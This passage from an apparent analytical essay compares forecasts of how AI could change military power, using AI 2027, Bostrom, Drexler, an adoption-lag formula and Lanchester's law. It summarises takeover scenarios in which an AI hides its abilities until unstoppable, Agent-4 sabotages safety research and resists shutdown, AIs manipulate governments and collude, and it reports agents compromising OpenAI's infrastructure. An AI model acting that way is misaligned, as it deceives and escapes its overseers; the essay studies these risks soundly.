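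He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect. If a century of military technology arrives within a decade, progress is at least ten times faster than usual, so a lead of two or three years amounts to 20 or 30 years of technology. He therefore concludes that older armed forces would become "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He expects the advantage to extend even to nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

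Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also start from the research workforce. They call the loop in which AI does AI research by itself an "intelligence recursion", and expect a superintelligence to speed up military innovation in turn. They think a state might then be able to win any conventional conflict, though its rival's nuclear weapons would still deter it, or might gain a "strategic monopoly" by neutralizing those weapons too.

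Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. *AI 2027* uses the same conquest to make a different point. Cortés had to flee the Aztec capital, and destroyed it only after allying with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, whose soldiers made up most of his army. For this reason, the scenario's officials worry much more about what a rogue AI could do with a foreign government's help than about what it could do alone. The conquest is a better example of political skill combined with some technological advantage than of technology winning by itself.

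Bostrom's argument relied more on planning. He defined the strategizing superpower as the ability to plan toward distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. In his takeover scenario, an AI first improves itself, which makes the takeover fast. It then hides its abilities while it prepares, and acts openly only when it is too strong for people to stop. The takeover succeeds because of this planning. The AI is an independent actor from the start, since no government has ordered the takeover.

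In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. His claim was mainly about research. He expected such AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, even after allowing for slow experiments and clinical trials. He also hoped that democracies could use a lead in AI to gain lasting military superiority, but he did not estimate how long that would take.

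His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* treats the image as a security problem. Amodei imagines that a literal country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027, and asks what should worry a national security adviser. The country might have hostile intentions of its own, or an existing government might control it and use it to seize power, with huge swarms of armed drones and a "virtual Bismarck" to advise on diplomacy and military strategy. The essay therefore distinguishes the dangers of AI as an independent actor, as a weapons developer and as a planner, but its rapid timetable still comes from AI helping to build better AI.

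*AI 2027* bases its timeline on AI as a research workforce, but its ending depends on AI as an independent actor. The claim about planning appears mainly in a footnote, where Agent-5 proves to be "by far the best strategist the US has" in every wargame and simulation. Agent-5 never has to fight a war. In early 2028 it becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing, and both governments accept automated forces to keep up. The two AIs eventually negotiate a peace agreement that serves their own interests. This is close to the takeover that Kokotajlo imagined in 2014.

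A takeover of this kind depends on persuasion and political access. *AI 2027* puts these ahead of weapons, and so does *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press. It warns of a "phantasmal war" in which AGI destroys a society's cohesion and its shared sense of reality. If either is right, comparing drones and missiles would miss the main danger, and forecasters would need evidence about persuasion rather than weapons research.

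### How the forecast dates have moved

The title of *AI 2027* made its timing look more certain than Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it was. They explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

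Their forecasts moved earlier during 2026. The first of their several milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate the date of full automation. The method measures the speed-up from AI as how many times faster engineers work with it than without it, and assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at full automation. On those estimates, the speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four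 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

The current speed-up is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, from a study by METR. From there, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings, or about 44 months, and puts the date in the spring of 2030. The date depends mostly on the assumption of steady doubling. Among people who accept that assumption, even a very large disagreement about how useful AI is today changes the date by only about two years.

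The estimates changed again in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was therefore making progress 1.7 times faster, which put events five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human research team in the world with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

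These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasters' own models had just failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large acceleration by November. They had underestimated the acceleration, which is a good reason to take the early part of the strategic-actor model seriously, but the error also shows that the model can be wrong by a lot within a few months.

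The revisions measure AI research and the business around it. They contain almost no information about armed forces because the scenario's military events are set in 2028 and 2029. One of its predictions about how a government would respond has already failed. By mid-2026, the Chinese government was supposed to have begun merging the country's AI projects into one national effort, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of this in August. One failed prediction is weak evidence, but institutions seem to have moved more slowly here than the technology.

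### A state in command or an AI out of control

If AI does become superhuman at research and planning, somebody or something still has to decide what to use it for. Amadori and colleagues find that the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree on how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become. The doctrines differ on whether researchers will solve the alignment problem in time, that is, find a way to make such an AI act according to its operators' goals.

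Where a state keeps control, the forecast is about the balance of power. The leading state uses its new weapons, or the threat of them, to disarm its rivals and stop their AI programs. But people within the state might want power for themselves. Amadori and colleagues describe a "snap coup", in which a small group takes over the government because it controls the AI, perhaps through a secret backdoor that an engineer has inserted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) similarly lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" separately from takeover by AI.

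A victorious state may gain nothing if it cannot control its superintelligence. International politics has no ruler above the states, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could give one state that position or "might itself become the hierarch". It would not necessarily have to break out of a datacenter to do so. Amadori and colleagues describe how armed forces could hand over decisions to AI one at a time, because each fears being slower than an opponent who has already done so. From the outside, this would look much like the gradual adoption that the enabling-technology model describes, and the difference would become clear only when somebody tried to take a decision back.

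The taxonomy suits individual forecasts better than the people who make them. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how a state could gain a strategic monopoly, but they also call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start an intelligence recursion at full speed. They therefore propose that rival states deter each other from starting such a project by threatening to sabotage it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race, but sees no particular reason to expect superintelligences to keep obeying people unless researchers solve alignment. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei in support of the dominance doctrine, but treat his 2024 essay as an example of the milder replacement doctrine.

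The dominance doctrine has an internal tension, because the more superhuman an AI is at planning against intelligent opponents, the harder it is to see how its own side's officers could supervise it. They would have to check plans that the enemy's best staff officers could not see through. A forecaster can resolve this by arguing that alignment will work, so that the AI will not try to deceive its commanders, or by expecting an AI that is excellent at research but has little say in strategy. Aschenbrenner can take the second position because his military argument needs only the research workforce, but a forecaster whose argument depends on the AI running the war cannot.

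### Services or agents

In the strategic-actor model, AI has a purpose, whether its own or its government's. The engineer Eric Drexler disputed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become superhuman at every kind of task without any single system that has goals and acts across the whole world. In his account, people would develop many AI services, each of which would do a limited task with limited resources and then stop. Some services could develop new ones, so AI could improve AI without any one system improving itself.

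A headquarters that worked this way might use one service to interpret images, another to plan supply routes and several competing ones to propose campaigns. Others would check the proposals for mistakes, and a commander would choose among them. The army could have better plans than any human staff could produce, without any of the services having aims of its own. Drexler accepted that people could also build agents, but he saw them as one product among many rather than the necessary form of advanced AI.

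The essayist Gwern Branwen argued against earlier proposals to build only AI that gives advice in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The essay argues that people usually want results rather than recommendations, and that a system that has to wait for human approval is slower and more expensive than one that acts. It also argues that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to try and how to use their computing time. If both arguments hold, a company or an army that limited itself to tools would lose to one that did not.

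In the military version of this argument, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect competition to push armed forces to hand decisions over to AI. Aschenbrenner predicts that promises to keep a human in the loop will be abandoned, as earlier promises not to connect AI to the internet were. Commercial development has so far supported Branwen's main point, because the leading companies have built agents and use them in their own research. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own agents.

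However, an agent that chooses its own steps toward an assigned goal is not yet an independent actor. Competing militaries want weapons that obey as well as weapons that act quickly. Branwen's argument therefore gives good reason to expect AI commanders with delegated authority. To predict independent actors, a forecaster must also assume that training will give AI aims that nobody intended and that nobody will notice in time.

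The dispute also affects how to count copies. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat 300,000 copies of Agent-4 as one actor because the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organization and have few internal factions. An individual copy does not resist being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself and gain influence. Drexler would presumably answer that people can give identical copies different tasks and have them check each other, and that older or different models can check them too. In the scenario, a check of this kind works. Agent-3, the older model, finds evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. But a committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because China is only two months behind.

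Drexler's argument is compatible with Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of progress in a decade, because a collection of AI services could automate weapons research about as well as a single agent could. But the argument casts doubt on the claim that AI itself will decide how to use the results.

### From better thinking to a military result

Strategic-actor forecasts tend to describe in detail how AI becomes superhuman, but only briefly how that wins a war. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in one sentence that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow things down, and answers that a billion superintelligent scientists will be able to do a lot. His Gulf War example illustrates the gap, because the coalition won with weapons it had already built and knew how to use, such as the American M1 tank, which had entered service in 1980. A superintelligence would at first give its owner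 a lead in designs rather than the lead in equipment and trained crews that the coalition had in 1991.

*AI 2027* is better in this respect, because it includes factories, workers and production figures. Its evidence that Agent-5 would be a superb commander is weaker. Agent-5 wins wargames, but a wargame contains only the features of war that its designers knew about and could represent, so these wins do not show how much a better plan would help against a real enemy.

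The usual defense of the forecast is that nobody should expect to name the steps a superintelligence would take. Bostrom warned readers not to assume that it would choose a plan whose failure people could foresee. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects the forecast because one plan looks foolish. But chess players start with the same pieces and can make any legal move as soon as they think of it. A commander can only use forces that exist and are in the right place, so better thinking alone does not decide the result.

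Hacking is the fastest way for an AI to turn a plan into a military effect, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down older armed forces through cyberattacks, even before anyone had deployed these systems widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* likewise describes the US government taking notice of AI when it sees a possible decisive advantage in cyberwarfare. But the attacker would still have to reach networks that aren't connected to the internet, disable enough of them at the same time, and use the advantage before the defender repaired them or fell back on radios and written orders.

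Destroying missile submarines would take many more steps. *AI 2027* suggests that perhaps a few thousand undersea drones could find and follow an enemy's missile submarines, then attack them all at once so that the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to design a drone quiet enough to avoid detection and with enough power to follow a submarine for weeks. Factories would have to build thousands of them, and ships would have to release them unnoticed near the patrol areas. Each drone would have to keep contact with its submarine and receive the order to attack through seawater, which blocks most radio signals. A political leader would have to trust the system enough to give that order. A superhuman engineer would help most with the design, but the attack would fail if any later step went wrong, since a single surviving submarine could still destroy several cities.

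## Why the two models give different speeds

For the submarine-hunting drones, as for most new weapons, the speed of military change depends on how much AI accelerates the tasks it can do and on what share of the whole job those tasks make up. A short formula separates these two factors and suggests that forecasters disagree mainly about the share.

### A formula for the adoption lag

Let T be the adoption lag if people do all the work themselves. The compressible share, f, is the fraction of that time taken up by work that AI could speed up, and s is how many times faster that work goes with AI. Everything else takes as long as before, so the new lag is

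T × [(1 − f) + f/s]

Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when extra processors can help with only part of it. For armed forces it is only an illustration, because nobody has measured f or s. All the values below, including a T of 20 years, are assumptions.

If f is 0.3, AI can speed up 6 of the 20 years of work. At s = 10, those 6 years shrink to 0.6, and adding the unchanged 14 gives a total of 14.6 years. If f is 0.9, AI can speed up 18 years, which shrink to 1.8 at the same s, and adding the unchanged 2 gives a total of 3.8 years.

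| Compressible share | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.6 years | 14.1 years | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |

Most of the difference comes from f. With f at 0.3, making the AI another ten times faster shortens the lag by about half a year, while raising f to 0.9 shortens it by almost eleven years. With f at 0.9, an AI only twice as fast as people gives a lag of 11 years, which is shorter than the 14 years that remain at f = 0.3 even if the AI is infinitely fast.

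Many arguments for rapid change are arguments for a large s. *AI 2027*, for example, describes 300,000 fast-thinking copies of Agent-4, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive work of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. But however large s is, a 20-year lag can shrink to two years only if at least 90 percent of it is compressible. Speed matters more as f approaches 1, so the most extreme forecasts need both a large s and an f close to 1.

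### Which steps AI could speed up

The compressible share, f, is small if AI writes the software but people still have to install it, test it and learn to use it, and large if AI does those things too. The table below divides the 20 years among eight steps to show how ordinary disagreements can produce values of f as far apart as 0.3 and 0.9. The years are invented, but the reasons follow each side's arguments. Individual writers differ, and many would answer "partly" where the table has a yes or a no.

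| Step | Assumed years | Compressible in the enabling-technology model? | Compressible in the strategic-actor model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 | Yes. AI writes code quickly. | Yes. AI also connects it to existing systems. |
| Design | 3 | Yes. AI helps engineers compare designs. | Yes. Many copies of the AI work on designs at once. |
| Testing | 3 | No. Field trials take time, and data on war is scarce. | Yes. Simulations replace most trials, and AI learns more from the rest. |
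| Production | 4 | No. Factories and components are missing. | Yes. AI plans the factories and robots work in them. |
| Training | 2 | No. People learn at human speed. | Yes. AI replaces most of the people who would need it. |
| Doctrine | 2 | No. Officers have to agree on it and practice it. | Yes. AI writes it and carries it out. |
| Legal authority | 2 | No. Laws, budgets and reviews have their own timetables. | No. A government still has to decide, though it may hurry. |
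| Trust | 1 | No. Commanders need experience with the system. | Yes. Test results and fear of losing persuade them. |

The enabling-technology model includes only software and design, which make up 6 of the 20 years, so f is 0.3. The strategic-actor model includes everything except legal authority, so f is 0.9. Because both models include software and design, evidence that AI has become better at writing code does little to show which is right.

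The strategic-actor model assumes that fewer people will need training, not that they will learn faster. An air force without pilots needs no flight schools, but one that requires a human crew in every aircraft gives up most of this saving.

Both forecasts are sensitive to a mistake about a single step. If AI turns out not to speed up testing, the fast forecast's f falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and its lag at s = 10 rises from 3.8 years to 6.5. If robots do speed up production, the slow forecast's f rises to 0.5, and its lag falls from 14.6 years to 11.

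Some people who expect very fast technical progress also expect the human steps to stay slow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Aschenbrenner, expect a century of progress within a decade, but they think it will be uneven. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and other work that researchers can do by reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. They think human decisions and official schedules will be harder to speed up. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly because the agency had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

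MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people will have to decide too fast, rather than concluding that such meetings will hold up progress. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, they calculate, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. So a slow step can delay everything after it, or people can rush it. An army that cuts a two-year weapons review to two months gets its weapon sooner, but the weapon may fire on its own side, and the formula would include only the shorter lag, not this risk.

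### The dispute over diffusion

The best-known argument about the compressible share is mostly about the civilian economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published two weeks after *AI 2027*, argued that AI would transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. It argued that AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications each move at their own pace. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan added that slow adoption also slows invention, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

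Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of games against itself to become better at chess than any human. Cars could also learn from experience, but their makers had to show they were safe before letting them drive more, so a similar process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor had also examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, such as commit a crime. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

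The AI Futures Project replied that these examples came from unusually cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive adopters would set the pace. A hospital might spend millions of dollars and hold many meetings over a tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors had started consulting ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals, and one study found that 76 percent had used it for clinical decisions. The project's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies can use their newest models immediately, and a superintelligence could later help them overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The project also pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars might reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns, which could improve.

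The reply is convincing about AI companies but less so about armies. As evidence of military adoption, it cited contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department had signed with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. A contract shows that a government is willing to pay for the technology, but most of the eight steps remain. A lieutenant can ask a chatbot to check a supply plan as easily as a doctor can ask about a diagnosis, but can't connect it to a missile battery on their own. Within an army, adoption can go no faster than the slowest necessary step. The argument about aggressive adopters applies better to competition between armies, since the rivals of the fastest adopter have to respond or risk losing.

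In a later guide in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that "deployment is not diffusion" and looked at how much people use a tool and what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. Many of the doctors who reported using AI were transcribing notes, and the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen in a year from 11 percent to about 12. Both sides' figures are now more than a year old and may no longer reflect current use.

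The guide also explained why the original essay said so little about AI improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many limits on AI's power lie outside the software, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In the formula, they expect self-improvement to raise s but not f. The AI Futures Project expects it to raise f as well, because a sufficiently capable AI could do the integrating itself or get people to change the rules. This seems to be the most important disagreement between the two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds.

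In November 2025 both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Before then, automating one part of AI research mostly moves the bottleneck to another part, and industries hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust AI and build what it needs. They also agreed that if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

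Both sides therefore expect f to be fairly low now and high if strong AGI arrives. They disagree about when, or whether, it will. Three of the people behind *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and their forecasts have since moved earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

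Part of this agreement follows from the definition. An AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper, can also do the integration, so f is high almost by assumption. But the definition leaves open whether the AI would have enough robots, factories and official permission. Some parts of the statement's description of the years before strong AGI have held up better than others. Its signatories expected AI to remain mostly a tool that could not work alone for long, but by September 2026 OpenAI had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

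The AI Futures Project does not treat a fast pace as inevitable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and five co-authors have proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. They must believe that political decisions could still delay superintelligence by about a decade beyond their own forecasts.

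### Fast research and slow submarines

The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which research speeds up and military procurement does not. In this case, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so by 2040 the field is about where it would otherwise have been in 2130. Meanwhile, the US Navy is buying twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and can deter an attack only as long as enemies cannot find them. Before the last of the twelve first deploys, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of what planners would have expected by the time that submarine retires, which the paper's figures imply is around 2080.

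The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting when it might happen, but they do point to research in progress. Engineers have long tried to use AI to separate the faint magnetic signal of a submarine's hull from background noise. AI also shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Such superconductors would make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical in the field.

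The example compares the latest science with submarines that already exist, but the country hunting them has an adoption lag too. If a discovery made in 2040 takes 14.6 years to become a working network of sensors, as in the slow forecast, the network would be ready in about 2055. The last of the submarines would still have about 25 years left to serve. A warship designed to serve for decades can therefore become vulnerable even if its enemy adapts slowly. The navy that owns the submarines would have at most about fifteen years to change its tactics or develop countermeasures, and less if it learned of the discovery late.

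The lag between discovery and deployment would also depend on what the researchers discovered. Better software for sensors that a navy already owns might reach the fleet within months. A detector made from a new superconductor would need factories, ships or drones to carry it, and people or machines to operate it. The share of the lag that could be shortened might therefore differ greatly between two equally important scientific discoveries.

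### How unevenly AI research is being automated

AI research probably has a high compressible share because much of the work is digital, the users are experts, and an AI company can adopt its own model without a defense ministry's approval. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's coding agents did this work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

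If agents could do 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast. With 23 percent, it would go 1.3 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and probably keep some that agents would fail. It could also be larger, because agents save people time on tasks that the agents cannot finish alone.

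Success rates also differed widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

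The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) helps explain what those humans do. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The formula gives the same result. If f is 0.9 and s is 100, the work that AI cannot speed up grows from a tenth of the original lag to more than nine-tenths of the new one.

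The 79 and 25 percent success rates are probably the most useful figures for military forecasting. Both are for work involved in running AI software, yet agents succeeded three times as often at one kind as at the other, so a forecaster can't assume that a step is compressible just because it involves software. Connecting a model to an army's old logistics database may be more like writing the code to run a model than like watching a training run. The army would also have to make the connection on classified networks that an enemy is trying to break into, which would probably lower the success rate. But the rate for longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so any estimate of f based on these figures will soon be out of date.

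### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single value of f for the whole period, although f could rise as AI improves. Suppose that f is 0.3 for the first five years and 0.9 after that, that s stays at 10, and that AI can help equally at every stage. The armed force does about a third of the work in the first five years and the remaining two-thirds in another 2.5, for a total of 7.5 years. During the first five years, an observer would see exactly what the enabling-technology model predicts. Slow military adoption today is therefore weaker evidence against the strategic-actor model than it may appear.

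The share of the work that AI can speed up can also fall, because more capable AI can create new work for the people supervising it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service that it used for training, restored it with many more restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. An armed force that discovered something similar in a weapons system would probably stop for much longer.

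Another simplification is that each step starts when the previous one ends. In practice, an army can train crews while a factory builds their vehicles. Suppose software development and factory construction each take 20 years and happen at the same time. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, a forecaster who sets f at 0.5, because software is half the work, would expect a lag of 11 years. The army would still wait 20 years for the factories. The speedup depends on how much AI can shorten the longest chain of dependent steps, which a forecaster who counts hours of work could easily overestimate.

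The formula also describes only one armed force, although the balance of power depends on several. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a small lead in AI might not be decisive even if a very large one would be. A rival that fell behind could steal the leader's model, train its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotage or attack the leader's datacenters. They also suggest that slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly any country mass-produces new weapons.

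Suppose that a rival steals a model one year after the leader develops it. If both countries have a lag of 3.8 years, the rival finishes one year behind. If the rival's institutions hold its f at 0.3, it finishes almost twelve years behind. But if the leader has the slow institutions instead, the rival finishes almost ten years ahead. A country could therefore gain more by letting AI do the adapting than by having the best model first. However, it would also lose many chances for people to notice that something was wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a hurried race makes it more likely that no country will stay in control of its AI.

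## What a better strategist is worth in war

New weapons take years to build, but an army can act on a better plan right away, so a superhuman AI planner might shift the balance of power before any AI-designed weapon is ready. This would happen only if the difference between a superb plan and a competent one is large enough to decide wars and the enemy cannot cancel it out.

### Fighting half an army at a time

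Lanchester's square law can measure the value of a plan as well as a weapon. Taylor (1985), in *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory*, describes it as a mathematical expression of the principle of concentration, the rule that a commander should bring a whole force against part of the enemy's. Suppose two armies of 1,000 have the same weapons, but one commander manages to fight the enemy's two halves one at a time. In the first battle, the undivided army has a strength of 1,000², or 1,000,000, against 500², or 250,000. It wins with a strength of 750,000 left, or about 866 survivors. Destroying the second half reduces its strength by another 250,000, to 500,000, or about 707 survivors.

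To get the same result in a single battle, engineers would have to double the effectiveness of every weapon. The army's strength would then be 2 × 1,000², or 2 million, against 1 million. Dividing the remaining million by two and taking the square root gives 707 survivors again. The pattern holds if the enemy is split into smaller pieces, so fighting it one quarter at a time is worth as much as making every weapon four times as effective.

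| How an army of 1,000 fights an enemy of 1,000 | Survivors |
|---|---|
| One battle, weapons 30 percent more effective | 480 |
| Enemy in two halves, but the second arrives when the first has lost half its soldiers | 500 |
| Enemy in two separate halves | 707 |
| One battle, weapons twice as effective | 707 |
| Enemy in four separate quarters | 866 |
| One battle, weapons four times as effective | 866 |

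An analyst who treats AI as a 30 percent improvement in weapons, and assumes the battle is otherwise fought the same way, would entirely miss the gain from better strategy. A good plan could give as large an advantage as a generation of weapons engineering, which is the best simple argument for the value of a superhuman planner.

But the gain depends on how the armies fight. In hand-to-hand fighting, which Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) contrasts with modern combat at range, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The undivided army would then lose 500 soldiers in each of the two battles and have nobody left, the same result as if it had fought the whole enemy at once.

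Beating a divided enemy one half at a time also depends on keeping the halves apart. In June 1815, Napoleon put his army between the Prussians and the Duke of Wellington's British, Dutch and German troops, planning to beat one and then the other. He defeated the Prussians at Ligny, but they escaped and two days later reached Wellington at Waterloo in time to help destroy the French army. Napoleon understood the principle, but he lost because he could not control what the Prussians did after Ligny.

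Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, concluded from past battles that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an army twice as large as his own. Under Lanchester's square law, doubling an army's numbers quadruples its fighting strength, so by this rough estimate brilliant command is worth at most a fourfold improvement in weapons. If strength grows only in proportion to numbers, brilliant command is worth at most a twofold improvement. Clausewitz was thinking of European armies that resembled one another, and a general facing a badly organized enemy might do better.

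Few modern statistical studies address the question. In *Napoleon Was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves It* (2017), the analyst Ethan Arsht took several thousand battles from Wikipedia and compared each general's results with what an average general might have achieved with the same number of troops. Napoleon came first, with 38 wins in 43 battles, about 17 more than expected. The effect is large, but the method can't separate Napoleon's decisions from the quality of the French army, and it omits the battles that good generals avoid because they look hopeless.

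These estimates compare the best people with ordinary ones, and a superhuman planner might do better than either. Games hint at how much material such skill could replace. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* points out that even a brilliant chess player with only a king and pawns will lose to an ordinary opponent. It also guesses that in StarCraft, a more complicated war game, great human players could consistently beat a superintelligence if they had a 30-second head start. But chess programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, so great skill can make up for some missing pieces. Nobody knows how much it could make up for in a war, where the better strategist also has to find out where the forces are.

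### Skill below the level of the general

A plan also needs people who can carry it out. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that armies can survive it only with a difficult set of methods, which he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy from shooting back, and combine infantry, tanks and artillery. An army that hasn't mastered these methods becomes more vulnerable with every improvement in the enemy's weapons, while one that has gives those weapons few easy targets. In July 1944, for example, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks, supported by heavy bombers, and stalled after a few miles against a deep German defense.

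In Biddle's account, skill multiplies the effect of technology. His earlier article *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) applied this to the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show the effect of a 20- to 30-year lead in technology. Biddle examined computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting. The Iraqi Republican Guard had piled sand around its vehicles instead of digging them into the ground, which marked their positions without stopping American shells, and it had posted too few lookouts. American thermal sights and guns made these mistakes fatal. In the simulations, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided these mistakes, even though the technology was the same. A state with superintelligence could not count on its lead in weapons having the same effect against a more careful enemy.

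Biddle's work partly supports the strategic-actor model by showing that how an army uses its weapons can matter as much as what it has. But most of the skill he describes, such as digging a tank into the sand, belongs to sergeants, tank crews and junior officers, and a superb plan from headquarters can't replace it. AI could supply this skill too if it controlled the vehicles, and every copy would have it from the first day. The army would then need robots as well as a planner, so the forecast would again depend on factory production.

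In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), political scientist Alex Weisiger reaches a similar conclusion about attacking a competent enemy. He expects that an AGI that could simulate a complicated battle would find the route through the enemy's defenses with the fewest losses. But losses would still be heavy, because troops who concentrate to break through make an excellent target, and defenders who spread out, hide and give up ground slowly are very hard to break.

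### An opponent who tosses a coin

Weisiger also argues that planning has diminishing returns because opponents learn to be unpredictable. They can use what game theory calls a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several options with a fixed probability for each. Even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time against a good mixed strategy.

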